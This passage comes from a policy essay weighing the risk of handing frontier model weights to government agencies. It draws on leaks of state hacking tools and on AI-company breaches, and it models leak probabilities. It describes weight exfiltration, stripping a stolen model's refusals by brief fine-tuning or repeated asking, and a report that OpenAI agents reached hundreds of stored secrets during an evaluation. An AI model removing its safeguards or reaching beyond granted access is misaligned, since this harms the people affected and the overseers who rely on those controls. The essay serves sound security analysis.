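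Other facts fit less well. The first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian spy. If that company was Trenchant, the customer may have been an allied government using the kit legitimately. If it was another company, the kit had already spread by February 2025, possibly by a different path. Kaspersky also concluded that Coruna was a single, consistently designed framework, while Williams sold his components one at a time. One "component" could have been the whole framework, but nobody has shown that it was.

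An insider other than Williams could also have sold the kit, or someone could have stolen it from a customer. Symantec's preferred explanation for the Chinese copies of NSA tools was that a target captured them during an attack. That explanation is less convincing here because the criminals had a debug version, which developers use for testing and which contained the exploits' internal names. A target would not normally receive that version, which suggests that somebody copied files from the developer or a paying customer.

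Each claim depends on the one before it, so doubts accumulate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an American contractor having built Coruna is 85%, that the chance of the contractor being Trenchant is then 80%, and that the chance of the kit having leaked through Williams is then 50%. The chance that the whole story is true would be

$$0.85 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.34.$$

Even if the account linking Williams to Coruna is the most likely one, some part of it is probably wrong. The argument about state custody doesn't depend on all of it, because the Williams case is proven without Coruna, and Coruna shows how far a kit can spread regardless of who leaked it.

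### What has happened since March 2026

Nothing published since March has settled who leaked Coruna, but researchers have learned that criminals now use it widely, often together with a second kit, DarkSword. iVerify (2026) found DarkSword through a suspicious web address on the same infrastructure that the Russian group had used for Coruna. DarkSword attacks newer versions of iOS, 18.4 to 18.6.2, which were still running on up to 270 million devices. The shared infrastructure shows that the two kits had a user in common, but it isn't evidence that Trenchant or any other American company built DarkSword.

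*An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a newer version of DarkSword appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week of DarkSword's disclosure. Criminals could then get it without a broker. In one case from iVerify's annual report, a variant began infecting an iPhone when an Instagram ad loaded, without the user tapping anything. Another group bought web traffic from an operation that had taken over more than 660 expired domains. Websites that still loaded code from those domains received an estimated 135 million visits a month, but most visitors would not have had a vulnerable iPhone, and the researchers didn't report how many phones were infected.

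*MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) described a separate advertising operation that used kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families and targeted people in over 47 countries. It linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation between May and November 2026. By November, criminal attacks made up most of the detections in one security report, according to AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026). In December, WhatsApp announced that it would make people with vulnerable iPhones update iOS (The Hacker News, *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks*, 2026).

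Updating to the latest version of iOS protects a device from Coruna. But criminals were still making money from the kit almost three years after Apple fixed the newest flaw used by its browser exploits.

### Losses in other countries

The best-documented cases are American partly because American prosecutors publish detailed charges and American companies publish their investigations of attacks. The known leaks include tools lost by other states and their suppliers, but they can't show whether the United States loses a larger share of its tools than others do, because nobody knows how many secret tools each government holds.

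In March 2019 someone using the name Lab Dookhtegan began posting the tools of OilRig, a hacking group that researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry. The posts, on the messaging service Telegram, included source code, data from dozens of victims, and the names and photographs of supposed Iranian officers. Security researchers confirmed that the tools were genuine. The tools were much simpler than EternalBlue, and no worldwide outbreak followed. The leaker appeared to want to expose the Iranian government, but nobody has established whether they were an insider.

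Later that year, the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that Turla, a Russian espionage group, had obtained Iranian hacking tools and broken into the systems that Iranian hackers used to control their attacks. Turla used the tools against victims in more than 35 countries. The agencies thought the Iranians almost certainly did not know about it. Victims could mistake an attack by Turla for one by Iran.

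In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor that hacked foreign governments and dissidents for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The files included contracts, product manuals, lists of targets and chats in which employees complained about their pay. Many people suspected a disgruntled employee, but the leaker's identity is not public. The files were mostly documents, so criminals could do little with them. They were more useful to investigators, and in March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers.

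Working code did much more immediate damage in July 2015, when a hacker published 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files included an exploit for an unpatched flaw in Adobe's Flash Player. Within days, criminals had added it to the kits they rented to one another.

The case most like Williams's comes from Israel, where prosecutors in 2018 charged a former programmer at the spyware company NSO Group. They said he had searched online for ways around the company's controls on external drives, copied its code and tried to sell it for $50 million in cryptocurrency. He hid the drive under his mattress. NSO said that nobody else had received the code. This was partly luck, because the intended buyer reported him to the company.

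## Whether governments keep secrets better than AI companies

Outsiders can't weigh the losses at the NSA, the CIA and Trenchant against the secrets that governments and their suppliers have kept, because an agency that has kept an exploit secret for ten years doesn't announce it. The known losses make governments and their suppliers look bad at protecting dangerous files. The record of AI companies looks much better, partly because it covers far fewer years.

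### Two records that are hard to compare

To calculate how often an agency loses hacking tools, we would need to know how many it has held and for how long, but governments keep both numbers secret. Losing 200 tools in twenty years would be a terrible record for an agency that had held 250 and quite a good one for an agency that had held 20,000.

Hacking tools also leak in bulk. Schulte copied the CIA's whole archive in one evening. An agency that lost its archive would probably also lose any model weights stored there, so the more useful figure is the chance that it loses the archive in a given year.

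The public record allows a very rough estimate. Suppose the NSA and the CIA have each held large collections of hacking tools for twenty years. Each has lost one such collection that the public knows about. Two losses in 40 agency-years is 5% a year per agency. With only two events, chance strongly affects the estimate, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 18%.

For the companies, suppose that five of them have each held models worth stealing for four years, with no confirmed theft of the weights. If the true risk for each company were *r* a year, the chance of such a clean record over 20 company-years would be

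$$(1-r)^{20}.$$

If the annual chance of a loss is 5%, the chance of a clean record is 36%, and even at 14% a year it is still about 5%. The clean record is therefore consistent with the companies being much safer than the agencies or nearly three times as likely to lose their files. Other choices of agencies and years would change these figures, but it is hard to find one that separates the two ranges.

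Both counts leave out thefts that nobody noticed. Defenders can sometimes catch a stolen exploit when a thief uses it on somebody's computer, as Symantec and Check Point did with copies of NSA tools. But a thief can run a stolen model in a private data center without touching anyone else's computer. So the absence of known thefts is weaker evidence of good security at an AI company than at an agency that holds exploits.

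AI companies' security has also been tested less so far. Foreign intelligence services have been attacking the NSA and the CIA for decades, but they have had a strong reason to steal model weights for only a few years.

The government's record includes at least one probable success. The CIA had protected the folder with the final versions of its tools better than the rest, and Schulte apparently didn't get it. An agency might give a frontier model the same protection, though this would be harder if hundreds of analysts needed the model every day.

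### What AI companies have lost

In July 2024, The New York Times revealed that a hacker had broken into an online forum for OpenAI staff in 2023 and read employees' discussions of how they design models. The newspaper reported that the hacker didn't get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023, but it didn't tell the public or the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That belief may well have been right, but the break-in was missing from the company's public record for more than a year.

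AI companies have dishonest insiders too. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers into a notes program on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files contained know-how rather than model weights, but his method was no more sophisticated than that of Williams, who used a portable drive.

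In 2025, two people leaked keys that gave access to xAI's models. An xAI employee published the first on GitHub. A security company warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. A staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency leaked the second key in July. That leak counts against the government at least as much as against xAI.

Anthropic limited Mythos to a small number of vetted partners because of the model's hacking capabilities, but an unauthorized group still got access through a vendor. The group could use the model but did not obtain its weights.

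In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into some of the company's research computers during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but it improves if the imitator can see the reasoning behind each answer, so developers tend to hide that reasoning. In October 2026 the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long session so that the model can continue it. Townsend (2026) explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build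 Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces between models and could have made distillation cheaper.

Distillation shouldn't count towards *p*, the chance that the developer loses its weights, because the imitator never gets them. Distillation would continue whether or not a government held a copy. But an account for government testers, with fewer filters and looser limits, would be unusually useful to an imitator who stole it.

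### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though a year later there is a possible exception. They also mentioned other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems.

Fireworks AI is a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. It began telling customers the next day and initially said it had found no unauthorized access to their models or datasets. On October 24, intruders got in again. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines and had been attacked the day before.

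Fireworks published a fuller account on November 9, blaming the first break-in on a well-known criminal group seeking money. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that the company confirmed the intruders had accessed some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. The article links the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals sell access to models that someone else pays for.

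Whether this is the first confirmed theft of weights depends on how strictly the term is defined, because access isn't the same as copying, the files were incomplete, and they belonged to customers of a hosting company. Many of the models that Fireworks runs are adapted from open-weight models that anyone can download. No confirmed theft of a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears to have become public, so Bengio and colleagues' finding still holds for the models a government would want in custody. Anonymous insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states regularly steal such models. They may be right, but nobody has confirmed it.

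The Fireworks case does show that ordinary criminals can reach weights through a supplier. It also shows that a company's first statement after a breach may be too optimistic, though an agency's may be too.

The two older leaks that RAND counted are more relevant to hand-over, because in both cases the developer had given the model to somebody else. Meta had sent its weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer. The two best-known leaks of leading models therefore apparently came from copies held by others, not from the developers' own servers. Two cases are very few, though, and neither recipient had an intelligence agency's guards or clearances. Meta and Mistral also had much less to lose than a developer would with a model too dangerous to release.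 Still, for an argument against hand-over based on the companies' record, these leaks are better evidence than the break-ins at OpenAI.

### Mythos and the classified systems

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. If the claim is literally true, an agency's classified network would be a terrible place to store frontier models.

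Twelve days later, a U.S. official speaking anonymously to the Associated Press gave a milder account. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that Anthropic and U.S. intelligence agencies had run the tests together under Project Glasswing. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

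Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later regretted leaving out caveats after some readers concluded that Mythos really had hacked the NSA. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi wrote that it "would be a mistake to read that literally" and that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Joshi's explanation is an informed guess, since he didn't claim to have seen the test. Straight Arrow describes the test as a red-team exercise in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks.

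Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, so he had a reason to choose the most striking version of what Rudd told him. But he is also vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and would normally hear about such tests from the people who ran them. The truth could be anywhere between the two accounts.

Several undisclosed conditions would make a large difference:

- Did the testers start outside the network, or did they already have an account on it? Red teams often start inside to save time, but a foreign hacker would first have to reach a network with no outside connection.
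- How much did skilled people help? A model that suggests attacks to an expert is less alarming than one that completes them alone.
- Which systems did the testers try? "Almost all" could refer to a handful or to hundreds.
- Did Mythos reach secret files, or only a machine on the same network?

Even if the milder account is right, a model like Mythos could raise the risk from insiders. Schulte needed an administrator session that he had secretly left open, but an employee who could use such a model on the network might find another way past the internal barriers within hours.

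On the other hand, the agencies can now fix the flaws that Mythos found, which should reduce *q*, the chance that the government loses its copy. The flaws would have existed even if the agencies had not had access to the model. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If so, attackers could find many of the same flaws with other models.

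The test doesn't show whether governments keep secrets better than AI companies, because nobody has published the results of a similar test at an AI company, and a company's network might have done just as badly.

### Breaches at agencies that would hold models

Real intruders have also reached agencies that might receive models. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, to break into the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees Los Alamos. Under S. 2938, the department could demand developers' weights. The department said that the attack had affected very few systems, and press reports mentioned no known loss of classified information. The intruders seem to have reached ordinary office computers, so the case is poor evidence about the closed network where OpenAI's o3 runs, but better evidence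 about the reports, emails and test results that would surround a testing program.

In 2026 somebody broke into the Homeland Security Information Network, which the Department of Homeland Security uses to share intelligence with police forces and other partners. In a July 1 statement from his office (2026), Senator Warner called the network's information "highly sensitive" although not classified, and asked the government to find out who was responsible and what they had seen. By early December CISA, which is part of the same department, was investigating AI-powered attacks on federal agencies, according to *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026).

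The NSA's internal classified network suffered outages in November 2026, and the agency closed its campus to most employees for an evening. *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported no immediate signs of a cyberattack. The director of national intelligence blamed maintenance, and *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cited a source who said this was correct. The outages don't belong on this list because an outage can stop analysts from using a model but doesn't give the model to anyone else.

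There is more direct evidence about how the NSA guards its secrets, but it is old. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general completed an investigation of the agency's security after Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken a huge number of classified files in 2013. The NSA had promised to tighten its controls. A press account quoted by Schneier, in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, lists what the inspectors found:

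- The agency did not consistently lock racks of servers that stored highly classified data.
- It had not meaningfully reduced the number of people who could download and transfer top secret files.
- It had not fully installed software to monitor what its most privileged users did.

The NSA had strong reason to act after the most embarrassing leak in its history, but it still hadn't finished the work three years later. It may have finished since. No comparable report on an AI company is public, so this comparison, too, has evidence on only one side.

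### The arithmetic of two copies

Giving the agency a second copy of the model increases the total risk, even if the agency guards its copy better than the company does, unless the company's own security improves enough to make up for it.

Take a yearly risk of 5% at the company and 3% at the agency. These numbers are illustrative, and they deliberately favor the government. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out in a year is

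$$0.05 + 0.03 - (0.05 \times 0.03) = 0.0785,$$

or about 7.9%. Over five years, the chance of a leak rises from 23% with the company's copy alone to 34% with both.

Let *p′* be the company's risk after the hand-over, once any government help has taken effect. The total falls below the original *p* only if

$$p' < \frac{p-q}{1-q}.$$

With *p* at 5% and *q* at 3%, this gives 0.02 ÷ 0.97, or about 2.1%. The hand-over would have to cut the company's risk by nearly 60% to break even. The table shows how the break-even figure changes with the agency's risk, with the company's starting risk held at 5%.

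| Agency's yearly risk | Total if the company's risk stays at 5% | Company's risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 3% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| 4% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| 5% or more | 9.8% or more | Impossible |

If the agency is as likely as the company to lose its copy, no improvement at the company is enough to lower the total risk. If the agency is five times as safe, a modest improvement is enough. Government security therefore matters, but it has to be much better than the company's.

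Timing makes this harder, because the agency's copy adds risk on the day it arrives, while government help reduces the company's risk only gradually. Bengio and colleagues note that companies could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Suppose government help does nothing for two years and then cuts the company's risk from 5% to 1% a year, well below the break-even point. Over five years, the chance of a leak would be about 25%, slightly higher than the 23% without a hand-over. With the same help and no second copy, it would be about 12%.

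Supporters of hand-over therefore need to explain why the government would help only in return for the weights. One possible answer is that officials take a model's security more seriously when they hold the model themselves. Another is that some of the help depends on classified intelligence that developers lack, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Warner's pilot program, however, would share some of that intelligence with developers.

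If the developer gives up its copy, only the agency's 3% remains, and the question of which side keeps secrets better decides everything.

### When the two risks are linked

The 7.9% assumes that a loss at the company tells us nothing about the chance of a loss at the agency. In reality the same thief, flaw or supplier might expose both. If *b* is the chance that both copies get out in the same year, the total is

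$$p + q - b.$$

If the two risks are 5% and 3%, the chance of both happening, *b*, is between 0% and 3%, so the chance of at least one happening is between 5% and 8%. Assuming independence gives 7.85%. Critics of hand-over who make that assumption are therefore presenting a total risk close to the highest these two numbers allow.

Shared causes are common. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program from the company SolarWinds. Both Microsoft and the Energy Department installed the update. The hackers viewed some of Microsoft's source code, while the department said the malware had reached only its business networks. If such events made *b* 1.5%, the total would be 6.5% instead of 7.9%. The second copy would add less risk because the company would also lose its copy in half the cases where the agency lost its own.

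Supporters of custody could go further and suppose that there is only one serious thief, who has time for one attempt and knows which copy is easier to steal. That thief would choose the company's copy, so the better-guarded copy at the agency would add no risk, and the total would stay at 5%.

This describes a foreign intelligence service choosing a target reasonably well, though in practice the service could try both. It doesn't describe insiders well. Schulte and Williams took what they could already reach, rather than comparing the security of several organizations and picking the weakest. A disgruntled analyst at the NSA can't steal the copy in a developer's data center, and a developer's engineer usually can't steal the NSA's copy, so the insider risks at the two organizations add up almost as the independent formula predicts. With these illustrative risks, the total is probably nearer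 8% than 5%, because insiders account for the best-documented losses of government tools.

When a company hands a model over to a government, the same people can end up close to both copies. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Such engineers may help the agency avoid mistakes, but a spy who recruited one of them might learn how both organizations protect the model.

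A link of this kind can raise *p* as well as change *b*, because the developer now has to trust more people, connections and deliveries. If the hand-over raised the company's risk from 5% to 6%, the total risk from two independent copies would be 8.8%, above the 8% ceiling calculated from the original risks.

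## Whether a stolen model would spread harm as a stolen exploit does

The risk depends on both the chance of losing a copy and what a thief could do with it. EternalBlue reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days. A stolen frontier model would probably cause harm more slowly, since the file is huge and runs only on expensive chips, but no patch could disable it. Measurements from 2026 suggest that it would give the thief an advantage for about half a year, after which anyone could download a similar model. The closest parallel to the NSA's loss is a leak of the vulnerabilities and exploits that an agency finds with a model.

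| | Stolen exploit | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Often small enough to email | 1 to 1.6 terabytes for a leading open model |
| Hardware | An ordinary computer | 8 to 16 of the newest AI chips, or more older ones |
| Skill | Little, if the code is finished | Engineers to get the model running, then less hacking skill |
| Uses | One flaw, or a short chain of them | Many kinds of hacking, and whatever else the model can do |
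| Effect of a patch | Protects every machine that installs it | Closes one flaw, and the thief can look for another |
| Loss of value | Fast on updated machines, slow on neglected ones | Mostly gone once open models catch up |
| Would the owner notice? | Perhaps, if someone finds the code on a victim's computer | Perhaps never |

### Copying a terabyte

The weights of the top open models come to about a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, copying them takes

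$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{10^{9}} = 8{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits a second it takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days. The largest models are now bigger than that. The cloud company Lambda gives the size of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, as about 1.56 terabytes, which would take 3.5 hours on the fast connection and two weeks on the slow one. A one-megabyte exploit would cross the slow connection in less than a second.

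Because of this difference, a limit on outgoing data protects weights much better than exploits. A model's answers are tiny compared with the model. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes a token, a connection capped at 10 megabits a second can serve about 6,000 people at once. A thief would need the whole connection for nine days to copy the weights, which would cut off all of those users. Using a tenth of the connection would be less noticeable but would take three months, and by then the weights would have lost a good part of their value.

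Compression weakens this defense. Barnett cites work by Brown and colleagues on how aggressive compression helps thieves steal weights. If a thief could shrink the file tenfold, transferring it would take 22 hours instead of nine days. The cap also has to apply to every connection out of the building, including backup connections. An agency that wants the same model on several classified networks needs some way to move a terabyte between them, and a thief may be able to use that route too.

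A cap on network transfers doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive. A drive that writes a gigabyte a second can copy a terabyte in 17 minutes, and an employee can then carry it out of the building. Schulte and Williams both took files from networks with no internet connection, so a cap would not have stopped them. An agency could therefore be well protected against a hacker in another country and still lose the weights to an employee.

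### What a thief needs to run the model

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the computing in AI data centers. The recommendation is about efficiency, so it is less of an obstacle to a thief than it might seem. A company with many customers gets more answers for its money from a large group of closely connected chips.

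The minimum is much lower. vLLM is free software for running models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes eight Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X chips as the easiest setup. The model barely fits on that single server, and with Nvidia's B200 chips it needs at least 16. A thief doesn't need American chips either, since the instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K3* cover running the full model on four Huawei servers.

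Almost any state could get the chips to run a stolen model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count of 30 countries with AI-capable chips in public cloud data centers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, but that matters far more for training a model than for running one. Barnett puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000, while a few are enough to run it. A state that can't afford to train a frontier model could therefore still run a stolen one.

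Firms can easily rent 16 chips. Criminals could rent them under a false name, hijack someone's cloud account, or buy them. A suitable server probably costs several hundred thousand dollars, far less than the $20 million Operation Zero was offering for the best phone exploits. There is also a black market for chips. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $40,000 each, that would be 4,000 chips, enough to run 125 copies of a model that needs 32 chips.

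Getting a stolen model to work may be harder than finding the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 stores its intermediate results in an unusual way, so the vLLM team had to redesign part of its software before the release, with Moonshot's help. Someone who stole only the weights of a secret model would have to do similar work without the developer's help. But Warner's S. 5061 would have developers give the NSA access to both the weights and the software needed to run the model. If the agency kept the two together, a thief could take both, and the stolen copy would be easier to use than weights alone taken from the developer.

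A stolen model wouldn't spread like a worm. The WannaCry worm used each victim's computer to attack the next one, so the attackers needed very little equipment of their own. An office PC can't run a frontier model, so the number of attacks depends on how many chips the thief controls. A gang with one server could run a few operations at a time, while a large state could run thousands.

If a thief published a stolen model's weights, as the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's hacking tools, anyone with a server could use the model. A foreign intelligence service would have little reason to publish the weights, because it would lose its advantage. A state that stole a model would therefore most likely use it quietly, which would look more like Buckeye's use of the NSA's backdoor than like WannaCry.

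### Refusals without a developer

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also scan requests and answers for signs of misuse and ban suspicious customers, but those protections run on the developer's computers and are not part of the weights, so a stolen model would keep only its training to refuse.

A model's refusals are learned and stored in the same weights as its other abilities. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge by briefly training the model on examples in which it answers forbidden questions. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples for less than $0.20, and a 2025 finding by AISI that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough.

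Qi and colleagues also carried out their attack on a closed model, through OpenAI's service for customizing models. Gomes takes this as evidence that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, and he is right that closed models have it too. But OpenAI can reject a customer's training examples or close the account. Neither measure would work against a thief running a stolen model on a private server.

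Often even the extra training is unnecessary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but that testers got past this by asking again a few times. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The safeguards on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI might hold longer, though probably not for long against someone who could retrain it.

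A developer can instead try to remove the ability itself. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured its next model's skill at writing working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. This should be harder to undo than a refusal, because the thief would have to teach the model the missing skill. But a model weakened this way is no use to an agency that wants to find flaws in its own networks. CAISI already gets many models with reduced safeguards, so the government's copy could easily be the version with the fewest protections for a thief to remove.

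### There is no patch for a model

When the NSA learned that it had lost EternalBlue, it could tell Microsoft, and Microsoft could fix the flaw. The owner of a stolen model can't turn to a software maker for a fix that would make the model useless, because the thief can ask the model for another flaw whenever one is fixed. Just Security reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws by the time the company announced the model in April 2026.

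Patches can even help an attacker with a capable model. A fix shows which code was flawed, and in open-source software the fix is often public before users receive the update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study of 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser, found a median gap of 19 days between a fix and the release that included it. Human experts in RAND's study of zero-days took a median of 22 days to build an exploit from a known flaw, so a typical Firefox user would have received the update about three days before an exploit was ready.

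A model shortens the 22 days. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the updates shipped. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox is one of the better cases because it updates itself, while companies typically take many weeks or months to fix flaws in business software.

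GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal anything to do this. That puts Firefox users at risk, but it also means that the theft of a secret model would add less danger than one would expect from its abilities alone. The added danger depends on how much better the stolen model is than the open-weight ones.

As a partial substitute for a patch, the owner can use the original model to find and fix the software flaws that the thief is likely to find. This only works if the owner knows about the theft, and an exploit written by a stolen model need not contain anything that identifies the model. A thief who uses the model for planning or research leaves even less evidence. This defense also helps only against hacking. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the owner can't use the original to fix weaknesses in people's immune systems as it could fix flaws in software.

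### How long a theft would matter

A stolen exploit loses its value as people install the patch, which can take years, as it has with Coruna. A stolen model keeps working just as well, but the thief's advantage disappears once everyone else can download an equally good one.

Several groups measured that delay in 2026:

- **General ability.** Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.
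- **Hacking, in July.** AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as a closed model from February.
- **Hacking, in October.** Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 was six to seven months.

The estimates range from three to seven months, with most of those for hacking in the upper half. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks that each need a particular skill, but about seven months behind in a simulated company network, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, but the simulated attack is closer to what a thief would want the model for.

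Open models can lag further behind in the most dangerous skills than the average delay suggests. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison fairly shows what a thief would gain. AISI warned at the time that its estimate didn't show whether open models would soon match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

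Open-weight models have now matched much of what Mythos 5 can do. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. A spy who stole Mythos 5 on its release date would therefore have had about five months before others could get a comparable model for free. The advantage may last longer for writing exploits, because Moonshot reduced that skill in its model.

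Five months is plenty of time to do damage, since WannaCry and NotPetya both began within three months of the NSA leak. But the delay does change the arithmetic of a government copy. Let *g* be the time from a model's release until an open model matches it, *h* the time from the hand-over to the release, and *s* the time from the hand-over to the theft. The thief's advantage then lasts for

$$h + g - s.$$

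If *g* is six months and the developer hands the model over 21 days before release, the shortest period that S. 5061 allows, a theft on the day of the hand-over would matter for nearly seven months. A theft three months later would matter for less than four months. After seven months, the copy would hardly be worth stealing, except to someone who wanted to study how the developer had built it.

This makes forgotten backups less worrying than they seemed earlier. At the same 1% monthly risk, the chance of a leak in the first six months, while the model is still better than the free ones, is only about 6%. Agencies should still delete old copies, but a model most needs protection in its first months, when an agency is also most likely to want many people using it.

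All of these estimates compare models that companies have released in some form. A developer that withholds a model because it is too dangerous may be much further ahead of open models. If the withheld model is six months ahead of anything released, and open models are six months behind the best released model, its theft would matter for a year. The public estimates are least useful for withheld models like this, which are the ones people most want in state custody.

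The delay could also grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks makes little difference, but a stolen American model would stay valuable for longer if Chinese companies didn't publish at all. AISI cautions that its results apply only to hacking, so they don't show how soon an open model would match a closed one's knowledge of biology.

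The thief's advantage also depends on the price of running a model, which is falling quickly. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and was about as capable on the short tasks. Some of that 45-fold drop may reflect Anthropic's profit margin rather than the cost of computing. A full attempt at the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. So a criminal who waits a few months may get much of the stolen model's capability and pay less to run it.

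### The exploits an agency makes with a model

An agency that uses a model to look for vulnerabilities will soon have a long list of them, and probably some working exploits. The agency can lose these even if it has never held the model's weights, and an attacker could use them immediately with ordinary equipment.

The lists are growing fast. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the organizations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by late May 2026, about seven weeks after the program began. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and 271 were in an early version of Firefox. In August, according to Axios, Z.ai said its own models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical. By comparison, RAND's study covered little more than 200 zero-days over 14 years. Attacking through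 a flaw requires an exploit, which Mythos can often write as well.

People can't fix flaws at that speed. While Anthropic's researchers were checking and reporting their first Firefox vulnerability, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each case, and they eventually filed 112 reports. Most software makers have fewer engineers than Mozilla to read such reports.

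The 10,000 figure counts discoveries, not flaws that remain open, so the number still unpatched has to be estimated. If people find λ flaws a day and each stays open for *T* days on average, the number open at any time settles at

$$N = \lambda T.$$

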